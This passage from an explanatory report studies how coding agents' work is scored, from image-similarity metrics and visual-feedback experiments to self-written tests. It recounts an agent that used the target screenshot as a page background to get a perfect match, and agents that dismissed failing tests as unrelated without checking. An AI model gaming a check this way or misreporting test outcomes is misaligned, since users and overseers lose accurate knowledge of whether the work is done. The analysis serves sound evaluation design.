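Block-match removes the reason to delete a misplaced element, but position similarity alone can reward the deletion, because Si and colleagues average position over paired blocks only. Suppose a page has two blocks of equal size, one placed perfectly and one off by 40% of the page's width. The average is 0.8. Deleting the misplaced block raises it to 1 but lowers block-match from 1 to 2/3. *1D-Bench* avoids this problem by averaging over every text block in the target, so a missing block lowers the score. It then combines its scores into one, with weights of 0.5 for the image as a whole, 0.3 for the presence of components and 0.2 for layout.

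The four component scores above don't measure the background, borders or pictures, and the position score doesn't account for a block's size. Text similarity gives every character the same weight, so one wrong character in a line of 40 lowers the score by 2.5%, even if it changes a price from $100 to $900.

### The Space Jam page

In December 2025, two attempts to copy an old web page tested these ideas. The page advertised the 1996 film *Space Jam*. Its links are small planets in a ring around the film's logo, on a background of stars.

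Jonah Glover, an engineering manager who posts as thecr0w, wanted Claude to rebuild the 1996 Space Jam web page from a screenshot. Glover tried grids and comparison tools, but the planets never ended up in quite the right places. In *Attempt to Recreate 1996 Space Jam Website Using Claude AI Fails*, Glover concluded that Claude could not do it, "or at least not with my prompting skills."

Readers offered advice in the Hacker News discussion *I failed to recreate the 1996 Space Jam website with Claude*. One proposed a test that would measure whether each planet lay on the ring and report how far to move it. Glover replied that neither Claude nor the image libraries could reliably tell which parts of the screenshot were planets. Another reader pointed out that this was unnecessary. The original image files were available, so a program could slide each one across the screenshot and keep the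 position where it differed least. For an image *A*, that position is

*p*\* = argminₚ Σ_*q* (*A*(*q*) − *x*(*p* + *q*))²

where *q* runs over the pixels of *A*. This is the squared error again, applied to one element at a time. The program tries every position, so it cannot get stuck as an agent can when it nudges a square around the example page, and it has no option to delete the planet.

A day after Glover's post, a developer who posts as theahura published a successful attempt using Nori, their own set of written instructions for coding agents. The developer gave Claude the screenshot and the original images, told it to take screenshots and compare them with the original, and added "You must be pixel perfect." In the discussion reproduced on frontpage, theahura reported typing 75 words in total for this version, including two short replies to the agent's plan. Following Nori's instructions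 to write tests before code, the agent built a test that counted differing pixels, which the prompt had not mentioned.

According to the project's README file, tilework-tech's *Space Jam 1996 Website Recreation*, the original star image did not exactly match the screenshot, which contained compression artefacts (small distortions caused by reducing an image's file size). After several failed attempts to align the stars, the agent questioned whether using the target screenshot as the page's background would be cheating, then did so and laid the navigation links over it.

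The project also contains a version that repeats the original star image across the background and places the other images separately. It differs slightly from the target. After complaints, theahura replaced the "cheating" page on the public site with this version (*Recreating the 1996 Space Jam Website Using Claude AI*).

The better page therefore had the worse score. The agent could not honestly meet the requirement of a perfect match, because no page built from the original images could reproduce the damage in the screenshot. One reader suggested taking a clean screenshot and trying again. Another had made a target screenshot in Firefox while Claude was checking its work in Chrome, and the two browsers can draw the same text differently. A loop that compares a page with a picture needs a threshold ε that allows for such differences. One way to choose ε is to open a page known to be correct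 in the browser the agent uses and measure how far that page is from the target.

The README draws a similar lesson: "optimizers will optimize your objective function, not your intended objective function".

The success is weaker evidence about why the first attempt failed, because the newer model may have mattered as much as Nori. Glover had used Claude Opus 4.1 and theahura used Opus 4.5, according to the README, which carries a warning that AI wrote it. The tools and prompts also differed, and theahura had an interest in showing that Nori made the difference. A reader who tried Opus 4.5 without Nori reported that it placed the images very successfully after strong hints about image processing, but did badly on the text at the foot of the page.

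### Ruling out the screenshot

A better image score would not have prevented this, because every score described so far compares only two images. If a page displays the target as a picture, *v* = *x*, so the pixel difference, MSE and LPIPS are all 0, and SSIM and the embedding similarities are 1. Even the component scores are perfect, because the text detector finds letters in a picture as easily as real text. The survey *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) warns that relying on screenshots "biases the field toward appearance-level correctness". A test has to examine something besides that one view to distinguish a page rebuilt in code from one that displays a picture of the target.

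The links must work, but that is not enough. The agent in the Space Jam case put links on top of the screenshot, so a test that clicked each planet could have passed.

Real text is harder to fake, because a test can compare the words in the page's code with the words in the target, and a screenshot used as a background adds no words to the code. However, an agent could add the words invisibly. Yang and colleagues try to prevent this by telling the agent that all readable text must appear exactly once and be opaque. They also forbid it to crop or screenshot the target, and for vector drawings they ban embedded images. These rules are part of a prompt, so somebody still has to check that the agent follows them.

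Checking the page at several widths can also reveal that it is just a screenshot, because a proper page rearranges itself to fit the window and a screenshot keeps a fixed shape. *WebCoderBench* (2026) loads each page in a simulated iPhone and looks for unexpected sideways scrolling. A fixed-width screenshot would fail this test, but one that shrinks to fit would pass, even though its text would be too small to read. Adding a target picture for each width would help, though an agent could then show a different screenshot at each one. Testing at some widths that the agent has not seen is safer.

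This requirement also rules out pages that contain no screenshot but fix every element at set coordinates. Yang and colleagues tell the agent to let the text and images in each region of the page follow one another instead. In the Space Jam discussion, one critic complained that theahura's page did not zoom, resize or centre properly, and another said that the 1996 original had adapted to the window. A defender replied that Glover had not asked for this in the post. The result met the stated goal but lacked things that a web developer would take for granted.

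Another method is to compare the code. *ComUICoder* (2026) measures how many small pieces of the original page's HTML structure reappear in the copy. A page made of one large image would score very badly, but so might a good modern copy of the Space Jam page, because the original used HTML tables for its layout and a developer today would use CSS. *Figma2Code* (2026) uses no reference code. It scores visual similarity, how well the page adapts to different screens, and how easy its code would be to maintain.

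The most direct way to test a page is to use it. For each task in *RefCraft* (2026), a script scrolls, hovers, clicks and types while taking screenshots, and a fixed set of browser tests checks, among other things, whether the controls change anything and whether the page handles abnormal content. An unusually long name, for instance, should push down the text below it, which cannot happen in a static screenshot. In *VISTA* (2026), people specify what to inspect and which interactions to try for each component.

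A page's appearance and function can differ widely in quality even when no agent is cheating. *WebCoder* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models copy multi-page websites. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 scored almost the same on the functional tests, 64.7 and 64.4 out of 100, but scored 23.3 and 51.3 for appearance. Averaging the two kinds of score would hide which one was weak.

It also matters how a benchmark or a training method combines these checks. *WebUIProof* (2026) adds a score for appearance to one for interaction tests, along with bonuses for richer code, to discourage pages that merely "look okay". With a sum, a very good appearance can still make up for some broken controls. Dou and colleagues multiply instead. Their reward is

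*R* = *G* × *Q*

where *Q* is a weighted checklist of visual and functional requirements, and *G* is 1 if the project builds and displays properly and 0 otherwise. A project that fails to run gets nothing, however good its code looks. Their gate would not stop the Space Jam trick, since a page with a screenshot as its background builds and displays perfectly well. But a user could add a condition that sets *G* to 0 whenever the page loads the target image or a piece of it, and the agent would then gain nothing from a perfect pixel match obtained that way.

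## Experiments on giving agents visual feedback

Researchers can use scores like these to test whether an agent does better work when it can see the result. The models that Si and colleagues tested in 2024 could barely use what they saw, but experiments from 2026 report larger gains. However, an agent that receives a screenshot usually also gets another attempt, and often advice from a second model that has studied the screenshot. Some systems also keep the best of several versions. Any of these could raise the score even if the agent never saw the screenshot.

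Let *Q*(*f*, *b*, *h*) be an agent's average score with feedback *f*, budget *b* (in rounds, tokens or money) and help *h* from other models. The effect of seeing is

*Q*(screenshots, *b*, *h*) − *Q*(text only, *b*, *h*)

with the same *b* and *h* on both sides. Few experiments hold both fixed.

### Looking at the program or only at its logs

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding with Eyes*, came close to this comparison using desktop programs. Each of their 984 tasks is to build a program that looks and works like a real Linux application, given screenshots of the application and a written instruction. A script then operates and checks each finished program, in nine steps on average. A task counts as solved only if the program passes every step.

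Their system, VF-Coder, divides the work between three copies of Gemini 3 Flash. A planner sets the tasks. An operator starts the program, looks at the screen, clicks and types, and reports any fault it finds. A fixer then changes the code. Liu and colleagues also ran versions with some of the sight removed:

| Version | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no debugging | 21.7% | $0.015 |
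| Debugging from code and logs only | 24.8% | $0.135 |
| Operator looks at and uses the program | 27.6% | $0.196 |
| Fixer also gets a screenshot of the fault | 28.3% | $0.206 |

Nearly half of the total improvement over a single attempt came from debugging without visual feedback. This solved about 31 more tasks, mostly because far fewer programs failed to start (3% instead of 25%). Looking at the program and using it solved another 28 but cost 45% more. Giving the fixer a screenshot solved six more, which could easily be luck.

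The operator both looks and clicks, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of seeing a program from that of using it. Two detailed scores for the third version are also identical to those for Cursor's command-line agent, which may be a mistake in the published results. The overall success rates differ, so they are the safer guide. Cursor's agent, which Liu and colleagues class as text-based, solved 25.5% of the tasks at $0.173 each. It cost almost as much as VF-Coder but did not match its success rate.

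Using the program helped less on static web pages, where there was nothing to click. On 80 difficult static pages, VF-Coder averaged 88.5 over the five Design2Code scores, while a simpler method, in which the model revises its page after looking at it once, averaged 88.7.

In *Rendering-in-the-Loop*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a more interactive task, rebuilding a web page from a video of someone using it. Their system, RILA, repeats the actions from the video on the new page and takes a screenshot after each. A second model, Kimi K2.6, compares the results with the original and suggests repairs, which the coding model carries out. After three rounds on 113 tasks, GPT-5.5's score rose from 55.7 to 63.0 out of 100, and the score of Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, rose from 40.4 to 50.3.

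The baseline models wrote each page once, while RILA allowed up to 50 steps in each of its three rounds. RILA also rehearses the actions on which the benchmark later grades the page, although the coding model never sees the list of actions. To find out which parts of the system mattered, Guo and colleagues kept the three rounds and removed other features from the small model's version, one after another:

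- Continuing from the latest version instead of the best one lowered the score from 50.3 to 48.6.
- Removing the screenshots and browser logs as well lowered it to 47.1.
- Rewriting the whole page each time, instead of making targeted edits, lowered it to 45.5.

The version without any of these features still scored 5.1 points higher than a single attempt, so about half of RILA's gain for this model came from extra rounds and a stronger model's advice. Only 1.4 points came from seeing the page run. Removing the features in a different order might change these shares.

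Guo and colleagues' results also show how much the second model helped. A version of the small model that they trained on web pages scored 42.8 in one attempt, 51.0 when it criticised its own work and 57.5 when Kimi K2.6 criticised it. They emphasise that the small model beat Kimi K2.6's single attempt (55.6), but it had advice from Kimi K2.6, which itself scored 65.9 with RILA.

### Five visual tools

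In both of those studies, the baseline agent either could not see its work or had only one attempt. Yang and colleagues tested whether better tools for looking would help an agent that could already look at its work and revise it. Their baseline agent ran in an ordinary Claude Code harness and could repeat the visual feedback loop any number of times. It also had Python image-processing libraries and could install more. Its instructions were not to ask for approval, because "there is no one to approve it".

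The tested version, VHarness, adds five tools. Each sends one or more images to another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, with a prepared question:

- `transcribe` describes the overall structure of the target, such as which regions a page has and in what order they read.
- `grep` finds every element that fits a description and returns its coordinates.
- `inspect` examines one area closely, reporting details such as its wording, font and colour.
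- `align` answers yes or no when asked whether an area matches a given text or description.
- `diff` compares the target with the agent's result and lists the differences.

The `grep` and `diff` tools are named after standard commands for searching and comparing text files. If the title of a poster is too low, for example, the agent can find the problem with `diff`, get the title's position in both pictures with `grep`, edit the code and call `diff` again. The agent decides which tools to use and when.

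Yang and colleagues tested three kinds of task, with 100 cases of each. The first used web pages, magazine layouts, posters and slides, chosen for their irregular designs. The agent received the pictures that appear on each page but not their positions. In the second, the agent had to reproduce detailed drawings in SVG, a format that describes an image as shapes instead of pixels. In the third, it was shown 3D objects from four sides and had to build them by writing a script for the modelling program Blender.

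The table gives the global SSIM (over the whole image) without and with the tools. The number in brackets is the ratio of the coding agent's output tokens with the tools to those without.

| Model | Web pages | Drawings | 3D objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.695 → 0.720 (3.3×) | 0.804 → 0.838 (6.3×) | 0.716 → 0.854 (6.3×) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.750 → 0.766 (2.6×) | 0.861 → 0.865 (4.0×) | 0.752 → 0.902 (5.8×) |
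| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.454 → 0.621 (4.4×) | 0.495 → 0.673 (5.8×) | 0.459 → 0.750 (6.4×) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.770 → 0.820 (2.0×) | 0.888 → 0.911 (2.2×) | 0.861 → 0.926 (3.0×) |

The tools improved the result in all 104 comparisons, which used eight or nine scores for each task. Many of the scores measure similar things, so the comparisons are not independent, but the direction is clear. The size of the gain varied by score. For GPT-5.6 Sol's 3D objects, SSIM in small windows rose only from 0.904 to 0.930, while the average squared distance between the surfaces of the copy and the original fell by more than three quarters.

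The results also give a reason to doubt an agent that says it has finished. Yang and colleagues did not fix the number of rounds, so each agent stopped when it judged the picture complete. On web pages, Opus 4.8 without the tools stopped after about 14,000 tokens, with an average SSIM of 0.45. With the tools, it worked for longer and reached 0.62. Without them, it had therefore stopped too early, apparently because it did not notice what was still wrong. The tools can also be wrong, since `diff` reports a match whenever Gemini detects no difference.

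### The second model and the extra work

Gemini's ability to interpret images could explain all of these gains, so Yang and colleagues also ran a test without Gemini. The newer GPT-6 Astra both wrote the code for the 100 drawings and answered the tools' questions about the images. Its global SSIM rose from 0.923 to 0.936, and its LPIPS distance fell by 17%. On eight of the nine scores, it improved more than GPT-5.6 Sol had with Gemini's help on the same drawings. A model can evidently benefit from asking a separate copy of itself narrow questions about a picture. However, the published token counts do not cover Astra, so it may have improved simply because it worked longer. To save money, the researchers also ran it with little reasoning, which may have left more errors for the tools to correct.

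In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol could ask Gemini any question in its own words. On 3D objects, this raised the global SSIM from 0.75 to 0.82, compared with 0.90 for the five tools. Access to the second model therefore accounted for about 40% of the five tools' gain in SSIM and about 70% of their improvement in surface distance. The rest presumably came from the prepared questions, which contain a good deal of human knowledge about inspecting pictures. For example, one has Gemini list differences in the order a viewer would notice them. When given some examples, the agent wrote similar questions itself but used them less reliably.

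A coding model that can't see images can rely on a second model to inspect them. GLM-5.2 accepts only text, but with the tools it scored 0.724 on 50 of the web pages, slightly above the 0.712 that GPT-5.5 scored on the same pages using its own vision. GLM-5.2 made an average of 733 tool calls per page and produced almost 700,000 tokens.

The other models also did far more work with the tools than without them. The multipliers in the table count only the coding agent's output, not Gemini's. GLM-5.3-Flash called the tools only 11 times per drawing, yet produced about 235,000 more tokens. The tools may have helped it mainly by getting it to keep working.

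Yang and colleagues partly address this by plotting the scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each time the agent displayed its 3D object. The agents with tools were ahead after the same number of displays, and they kept improving after the agents without tools had stopped. That suggests the tools made each revision better. But the agents did different amounts of work between displays, since GPT-5.6 Sol called the tools 243 times per object. The graphs also extend the last score of the agents without tools as a flat line, although those agents had stopped on their own and might have improved if told to continue. A fair test would make them continue until they had used as many tokens as the agents with tools.

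### Comparisons with equal budgets

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026) controlled the budget more carefully in *LiveWorkspace*. They had GPT-5.2 copy web pages, using two calls to prepare and write a first version, then up to three rounds of repair. The control analysed the target in ordinary prose and received screenshots of its own page during the repairs. The tested version, LiveWorkspace, had the same number of calls and token limits but worked from structured descriptions of the target and its own page.

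Each description *S* = (*H*, *A*, *L*) records which elements belong together (*H*), their positions, wording and colours (*A*), and how each group is arranged (*L*). The harness builds *S* for the target from the screenshot and keeps it throughout the run. After every revision, it builds *S* for the current page from the browser's data and calculates the differences between the two. In one case, the agent learned that a block of text should start 51 pixels from the left but started at 87. The harness also points to the part of the code that probably controls the element.

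| Method | Design2Code | ScreenBench |
|---|---|---|
| One call, no feedback | 91.2 | 80.7 |
| Control with screenshots | 91.8 | 81.2 |
| LiveWorkspace, before any repairs | 92.3 | 83.1 |
| LiveWorkspace, after repairs | 93.6 | 83.2 |

The figures are averages of five scores out of 100 on two collections of web pages. The extra calls and screenshots improved the control by only about half a point. LiveWorkspace gained another two points, but on ScreenBench nearly all of its advantage came from reading the target better before the agent received any feedback. When Xiao and colleagues supplied a description taken from the original page's code, GPT-5.2 scored 97.1 on Design2Code at the first attempt. Misreading the target therefore lowered scores by more than all the repairs raised them.

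This comparison was uneven because LiveWorkspace uses separate programs to recognise text and layout in the screenshot, and the control did not have them.

Another test shows why screenshots alone did so little. From the same starting pages, one round of repair with a screenshot corrected 34% of the differences but introduced new faults in 14.6 elements per page. With the full LiveWorkspace feedback, the agent corrected 54% and introduced faults in 5.1 elements per page. Both fault counts are high, given that pages in one sample of 50 had about 28 elements each. The count is strict, since it includes any change of colour, and it uses LiveWorkspace's own list of differences. But the separate Design2Code scores agree, rising 0.4 points with the screenshot and 1.9 with the full feedback. Giving the agent both descriptions without calculating the differences made the pages 1.2 points worse, which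 suggests that it needed the result of the comparison more than further information.

*Trace2Eval* (2026) measured how much coding agents improved their work on a second attempt, when given either specific criticism or only the original request again. The tasks were not visual. Both groups started from the same files and had the same limits. Repeating the request improved the average result in every configuration, and criticism improved it further.

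Sansford, Law and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation*, found a smaller effect from a second attempt at web pages. A 14-billion-parameter model improved by 1.5% when told to refine its page without feedback, and by 6.2% after one round of criticism based on a screenshot. The criticism came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model, so the difference reflects both the use of a screenshot and the stronger model's advice. The round with criticism also used about twice as many tokens in total as the refinement without feedback.

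*CUA-SWE* (2026) has a cleaner design for software repair. It compares agents that can use the running interface with agents that can only read and run code, giving each agent one attempt. It separately reports how many more tasks the agents with interface access solve when they have three attempts, so readers can see how much repetition adds by itself.

### Training a model to notice differences

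A model can also learn from visual comparisons during training. For *VisRefiner*, Deng, Yao and Zhang (2026) damaged working web pages in known ways, for instance by changing colours, moving elements or removing buttons. They added flawed pages written by a model, and trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model from 2025, on about 20,000 pairs of a flawed page and its corrected version. In a second stage, they had the model revise its own pages and rewarded it when the new version was closer to the target.

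Most of the benefit of training appeared in the model's first attempts, before it had looked at its own work. On the difficult Design2Code pages, these scored 85.6, compared with 76.7 for the untrained model. Looking at the result once and revising it added 0.7 points. Training also made revision more reliable. The trained model improved by 0.5 to 0.7 points on all three test sets when it revised, while the untrained model got worse on two of them.

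GPT-4o gained 5.2 points from revising the difficult pages, but visual feedback may not be the reason. Deng and colleagues took that figure from Si and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues point out that Si's revision method also supplies all the text from the original page. GPT-4o's largest gains were in reproducing blocks of text.

In VisRefiner, Deng and colleagues compared several versions of their training, but they didn't include a control trained on the same web pages using only ordinary pairs of screenshot and code. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from seeing more web pages rather than from the visual differences.

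### What further rounds add

The first round usually helps most. These are the average scores of the latest version after each round:

| Experiment | First version | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sansford and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (out of 10) | 7.58 | 7.96 | 8.05 | – |
| Deng and colleagues, trained model (out of 100) | 92.0 | 92.5 | 92.9 | 92.6 |
| Deng and colleagues, untrained model (out of 100) | 87.5 | 86.8 | 86.6 | 86.6 |

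The first round of criticism brought four fifths of Sonnet's total gain. By the third round, Sonnet had used about 20 times as many tokens as for the first version. The trained model improved for three rounds and then got worse, while the untrained model got worse at its first revision and never returned to its original level. In a five-round test by Xiao and colleagues, LiveWorkspace's score rose from 90.7 to about 92.2 in the first round and stayed there, while the scores of agents with screenshot feedback fluctuated. An agent that built a new description of the target before every round finished at 91.2, a point below one that kept its first description, evidently because re-reading the picture introduced new mistakes.

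A system can guard against bad revisions by keeping the best version so far, as RILA does. Its best score then cannot fall, so a rising curve of best scores doesn't show that the revisions are still improving. Even so, RILA's fourth round added only about a tenth as much as its first. *RECODE* (2025) turns pictures of charts into code. Its agent writes five new versions in every round and keeps the one with the lowest squared pixel error. The charts became more accurate with each round, but some of that progress would be expected from reliably picking the best of five versions.

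Choosing the best version can be misleading when another model judges the versions, though it is fair when the agent has a target to measure against. Sansford and colleagues report a 17.8% improvement for the 14-billion-parameter model if the best of its four versions counts, but the final version was only 8.7% better than the first. The same judge chose the best version and supplied its reported score. If four versions are equally good and the judge's scores vary at random with standard deviation *σ*, the highest score will on average be about 1.03*σ* above the mean of the four. Here, the best version scored 0.63 points above the mean on a ten-point scale, so a standard deviation of about 0.6 points would be enough to produce that gap even if the versions were equally good.

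### Requests without a target picture

Most of these agents had an exact picture or video of the right answer. The final score measured how closely they had copied it, and their tools could measure nearly the same thing while the agents worked. People asking for a new website or game rarely have such a picture.

The targets were also mostly still images, which can't show how fast something is moving. Yang and colleagues name the reliance on still images as a limitation of VHarness, which they did not test on programs that change as people use them. *AnimWeb-Bench* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used short videos of 124 animated web pages as targets. Coding agents copied the pages better when they could inspect individual frames and see their own results, but movement was much harder to reproduce than appearance.

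Sansford and colleagues are the main exception. They used 600 real written requests for websites as test cases. The requests came with no target to copy, so a model judged how well each page met the request and how good it looked. On 200 pairs of pages where people clearly preferred one, this judge scored the preferred page higher in 69.5% of cases, the other page higher in 22%, and the two equally in the rest. Sonnet's improvement from 7.58 to 8.05 was measured by this judge, which often disagrees with people.

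VF-Coder also improved websites built from written instructions, raising their accuracy on the WebGen-Bench benchmark from 31.8% to 41.8%. But it started from sites that another agent had finished, so the experiment compared that agent's work before and after further debugging. Gemini 3 Flash both repaired the sites and judged them.

LiveWorkspace lets an agent make small changes without a new picture. When a user asks for an edit, the agent changes its description of the target, then revises the page until it matches. In 100 artificial cases, such as changing the lowest of several cards on a page, it made the right change without altering the other cards 93% of the time, compared with 41% for an agent that edited the code directly. Unlike a request to make the page look good, these instructions had definite answers, which the agent could write into the description as a position, a colour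 or a line of text.

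## Experiments on tools and tests that agents write for themselves

An agent that is fixing a bug or adding a feature rarely has a picture to compare its work with. Instead, it often writes a test, changes the code until the test passes and reports success. The reliability of that report depends largely on how often the test passes when the code is wrong.

### The arithmetic of an imperfect check

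Suppose that a share *q* of an agent's attempts are right, and that its check rejects right work at a rate *a* and accepts wrong work at a rate *b*. The probability that accepted work is right is then

*q*(1 − *a*) / [*q*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *q*)*b*].

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 attempts, *q* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.1. The check accepts 54 of the 60 right attempts. If *b* = 0.3, it also accepts 12 of the 40 wrong ones, so 82% of the accepted work is right. If *b* = 0.8, it accepts 32 wrong ones, and the share that is right drops to 63%, barely above the 60% that would be right with no check.

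An agent can also keep trying until an attempt passes. With *b* = 0.3, a single attempt passes 66% of the time, and at least one of five independent attempts passes more than 99% of the time. Retrying therefore gets more work accepted, but the first attempt to pass is still right only 82% of the time, because every attempt has the same odds.

When tasks vary in difficulty, retrying makes accepted work less accurate. Suppose *q* is 0.9 for half the tasks and 0.3 for the rest. The work accepted at the first attempt is again 82% right. If the agent retries until every task passes, the figure falls to 76%, because most of the later passes are on hard tasks. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show that an imperfect check caps accuracy no matter how much computing power the retries use. They found that when wrong answers are penalized,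 the best number of attempts was often below ten.

Unlike retrying, repair uses the failure to improve the next attempt. It helps only if it raises *q*. If repaired attempts are right 80% of the time, the accepted ones are right 92% of the time with *b* = 0.3 and 82% with *b* = 0.8. An agent that adjusts its code just to satisfy a faulty test raises *b* instead.

### Errors shared by code and test

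When one model writes both the code and the test, *b* tends to be high, because a misreading of the request can enter both, as with the overlooked password link on the login page. If a fraction *m* of the agent's wrong attempts come from misreadings that its test shares, and the test misses other errors at a rate *b*₀, then

*b* = *m* + (1 − *m*)*b*₀.

For example, if *m* = 0.5 and *b*₀ = 0.3, then *b* is 0.65. Writing more tests of the same kind can reduce *b*₀ but not *m*.

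*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured part of this effect. The researchers had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write solutions to short Python problems, and kept one solution per problem with a hard-to-detect fault. Each model then wrote tests, either in the same conversation as the faulty code or in a new one that contained only the problem. Tests from the new conversation detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for those from the same conversation.

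When the models could see the faulty code, they apparently took many of their expected answers from it, like the tester of the faulty squaring program. Their tests' fault detection rate was 9 to 18 percentage points lower when they saw both the problem and the code than when they saw the problem alone. When they saw the code alone, the rate fell by only another two points on average.

Asking the models to reason step by step, or to question their own tests, did not solve the problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when told to question them and 4,374 when given only the problem description. The larger set detected fewer faults, even though both sets ran at least 95% of the lines of code on average.

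Writing tests first, in a separate conversation, is therefore an easy improvement, but those tests still missed three quarters of the faults. They probably missed some because the model repeated the same misreading in the new conversation. They missed others because the faults were chosen to be subtle, so the detection rates are lower than they would be for ordinary mistakes. An earlier study, *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024), also found that tests passed incorrect code more often when they were written with that code in view. Models seemed to be misled less by their own code than by other code, so the cause is probably not a bias towards their own work.

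A better model does not necessarily lower *b*. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that wrong answers from stronger models pass a fixed check more often, presumably because their remaining mistakes are less obvious. It also reports that using more models as judges can make a wrong answer more likely to be accepted if the models share blind spots, which limits what a separate evaluator can add.

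### Reflexion and the limits of self-repair

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) was an early agent that relied on its own tests. For each programming problem, GPT-4 wrote up to six tests and a solution. If a test failed, the model wrote a short explanation of what had gone wrong and used it in the next attempt. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, the share solved rose from 80% to 91%. On MBPP, a larger set of basic Python problems, it fell from 80% to 77%.

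Shinn and colleagues attribute the difference to false acceptances. Of the solutions that passed the agent's own tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP. These figures are shares of accepted solutions, not values of *b*. On MBPP, about 84% of the solutions that passed were therefore right, little better than the 80% for a single attempt without tests. False rejections may also have contributed, because 59% of the MBPP solutions that failed the agent's tests were right, so the agent was often instructed to change a correct program.

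In an example from *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025), GPT-4o wrote a correct function and then a test that expected 1 where the right answer was 4. When the test failed, the model changed the function and broke it. When it was instead given a record of what the program did at each step, without the test result, it left the function unchanged.

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, asked whether repair raises *q* when the tests are reliable. They supplied the tests and counted any program that passed as correct, which removed false acceptances from the experiment. They compared repair with an equal number of independent attempts. On 300 harder problems, repair did 5% better than independent attempts when GPT-4 wrote ten first versions and repaired each once, but 3% worse when it wrote two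 and tried ten repairs of each.

GPT-4's repairs were limited by how well it diagnosed faults. When human programmers explained the faults, the share of its repairs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. Current models diagnose faults far better than GPT-4 did in 2023, so these numbers are out of date, but the right comparison for repair is still an equal number of independent attempts.

### How well agents' tests separate right fixes from wrong ones

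Later experiments used real software projects, mostly through SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks made from problems reported on the code-sharing site GitHub. The agent receives the report and the project's code and has to write a patch, a set of changes to the code. Hidden tests then check whether the patch solves the problem.

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) checked patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet against tests that a model had written for the same problems. Of the 229 patches that passed, 50 (22%) failed the real tests. With GPT-4o, the share was 33%.

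Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error directly in *SWEPatchTest*. They collected 27,749 correct and 54,830 incorrect patches for 619 problems, and had 12 combinations of model and agent harness write tests for each problem. The last column of the table applies the formula to their results, with an illustrative *q* = 0.6 and inconclusive runs counted as errors.

| Model | Wrong patches rejected | Right patches accepted | Accepted patches that are right, if *q* = 0.6 |
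|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 50% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86% | 67% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74% | 76% | 82% |
| Kimi K3 | 80% | 41% | 76% |

These tests are much better than no tests, but they reject many correct patches. An agent that trusted GPT-5.6 Sol's tests would send back half of its correct patches for more work. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the best record, wrote tests that detected the original bug, accepted every correct patch and rejected every wrong one on only 9% of the problems. This standard is demanding, because each problem had about 133 patches and Lu and colleagues had removed the easiest problems.

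Some of the disagreements may not be the agent's fault. One problem involved a setting for several network addresses in the Caddy web server. The problem report didn't mention whether the order of the addresses mattered or whether an empty setting should produce an error message. The official tests checked the order, but GPT-5.6 Sol's test ignored it. GPT-5.6 Sol's test also required an error message when the setting was empty, which the official tests did not require.

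The official tests that supply the labels "right" and "wrong" are imperfect, because researchers, like agents, don't have the ideal oracle *G*. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method for strengthening these tests. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed. But the first version was too strict on 53 of the 500 problems, where it included tests that depended on details of one particular solution. The researchers had to revise or remove those tests.

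### Tests in normal use

Lu and colleagues used a fixed collection of patches from many agents, but in normal use an agent tests its own code and usually revises it until the test passes. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this situation with ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each agent built 73 software features in 263 stages. It received a written specification for each stage but no results from the hidden tests.

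The agents' own tests gave almost no information about whether their work was right. Their last test passed in 73.8% of the stages. Of those stages, 52.7% also passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages. These figures imply that right work ended with a passing self-written test about 77% of the time (1 − *a* in the formula), and wrong work about 70% of the time (*b*).

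Wang and colleagues emphasise that a pass was least reliable after a failed stage, when only 24.5% of the stages with a passing self-written test were right. But only 22.6% of all stages that followed a failure were right. After a successful stage, about 71% of the stages with a passing test were right, compared with about 70% of all stages. A pass was therefore very weak evidence in both cases. The large difference between the two cases came from *q*, since an agent that builds on broken code is much more likely to fail.

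Stages were right 55% of the time when their tests covered every requirement, compared with 42% when the tests covered only some. But a test can cover a requirement and still expect the wrong result. Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages that passed the agent's own tests, which covered every requirement, but failed the hidden tests. In 34 of them, the specification explicitly stated the behaviour that the agent had got wrong.

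In 236 of the 1,304 failed stages, the hidden tests could not compile, often because the agent had left out or misnamed something the tests needed. Many of the missing names were in the specification. An agent's own test would use the names in the agent's code, so the test would pass.

Agents also often dismissed test failures. In 367 stages the last test failed, and in 321 of these the agent said the failure was unrelated or had been there before. The agent had confirmed this by running the same test on the original code in only 23 cases. Still, 45% of the stages with a failing last test passed the hidden tests, so the agents' explanation may often have been true.

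The contrast with Lu and colleagues' results fits the idea that an agent's tests are more useful for judging other agents' work than its own, but does not prove it, because the tasks and hidden tests also differed. A direct experiment would run each agent's tests on its own wrong patches and on equally subtle wrong patches by other agents.

### Whether writing tests changes the outcome

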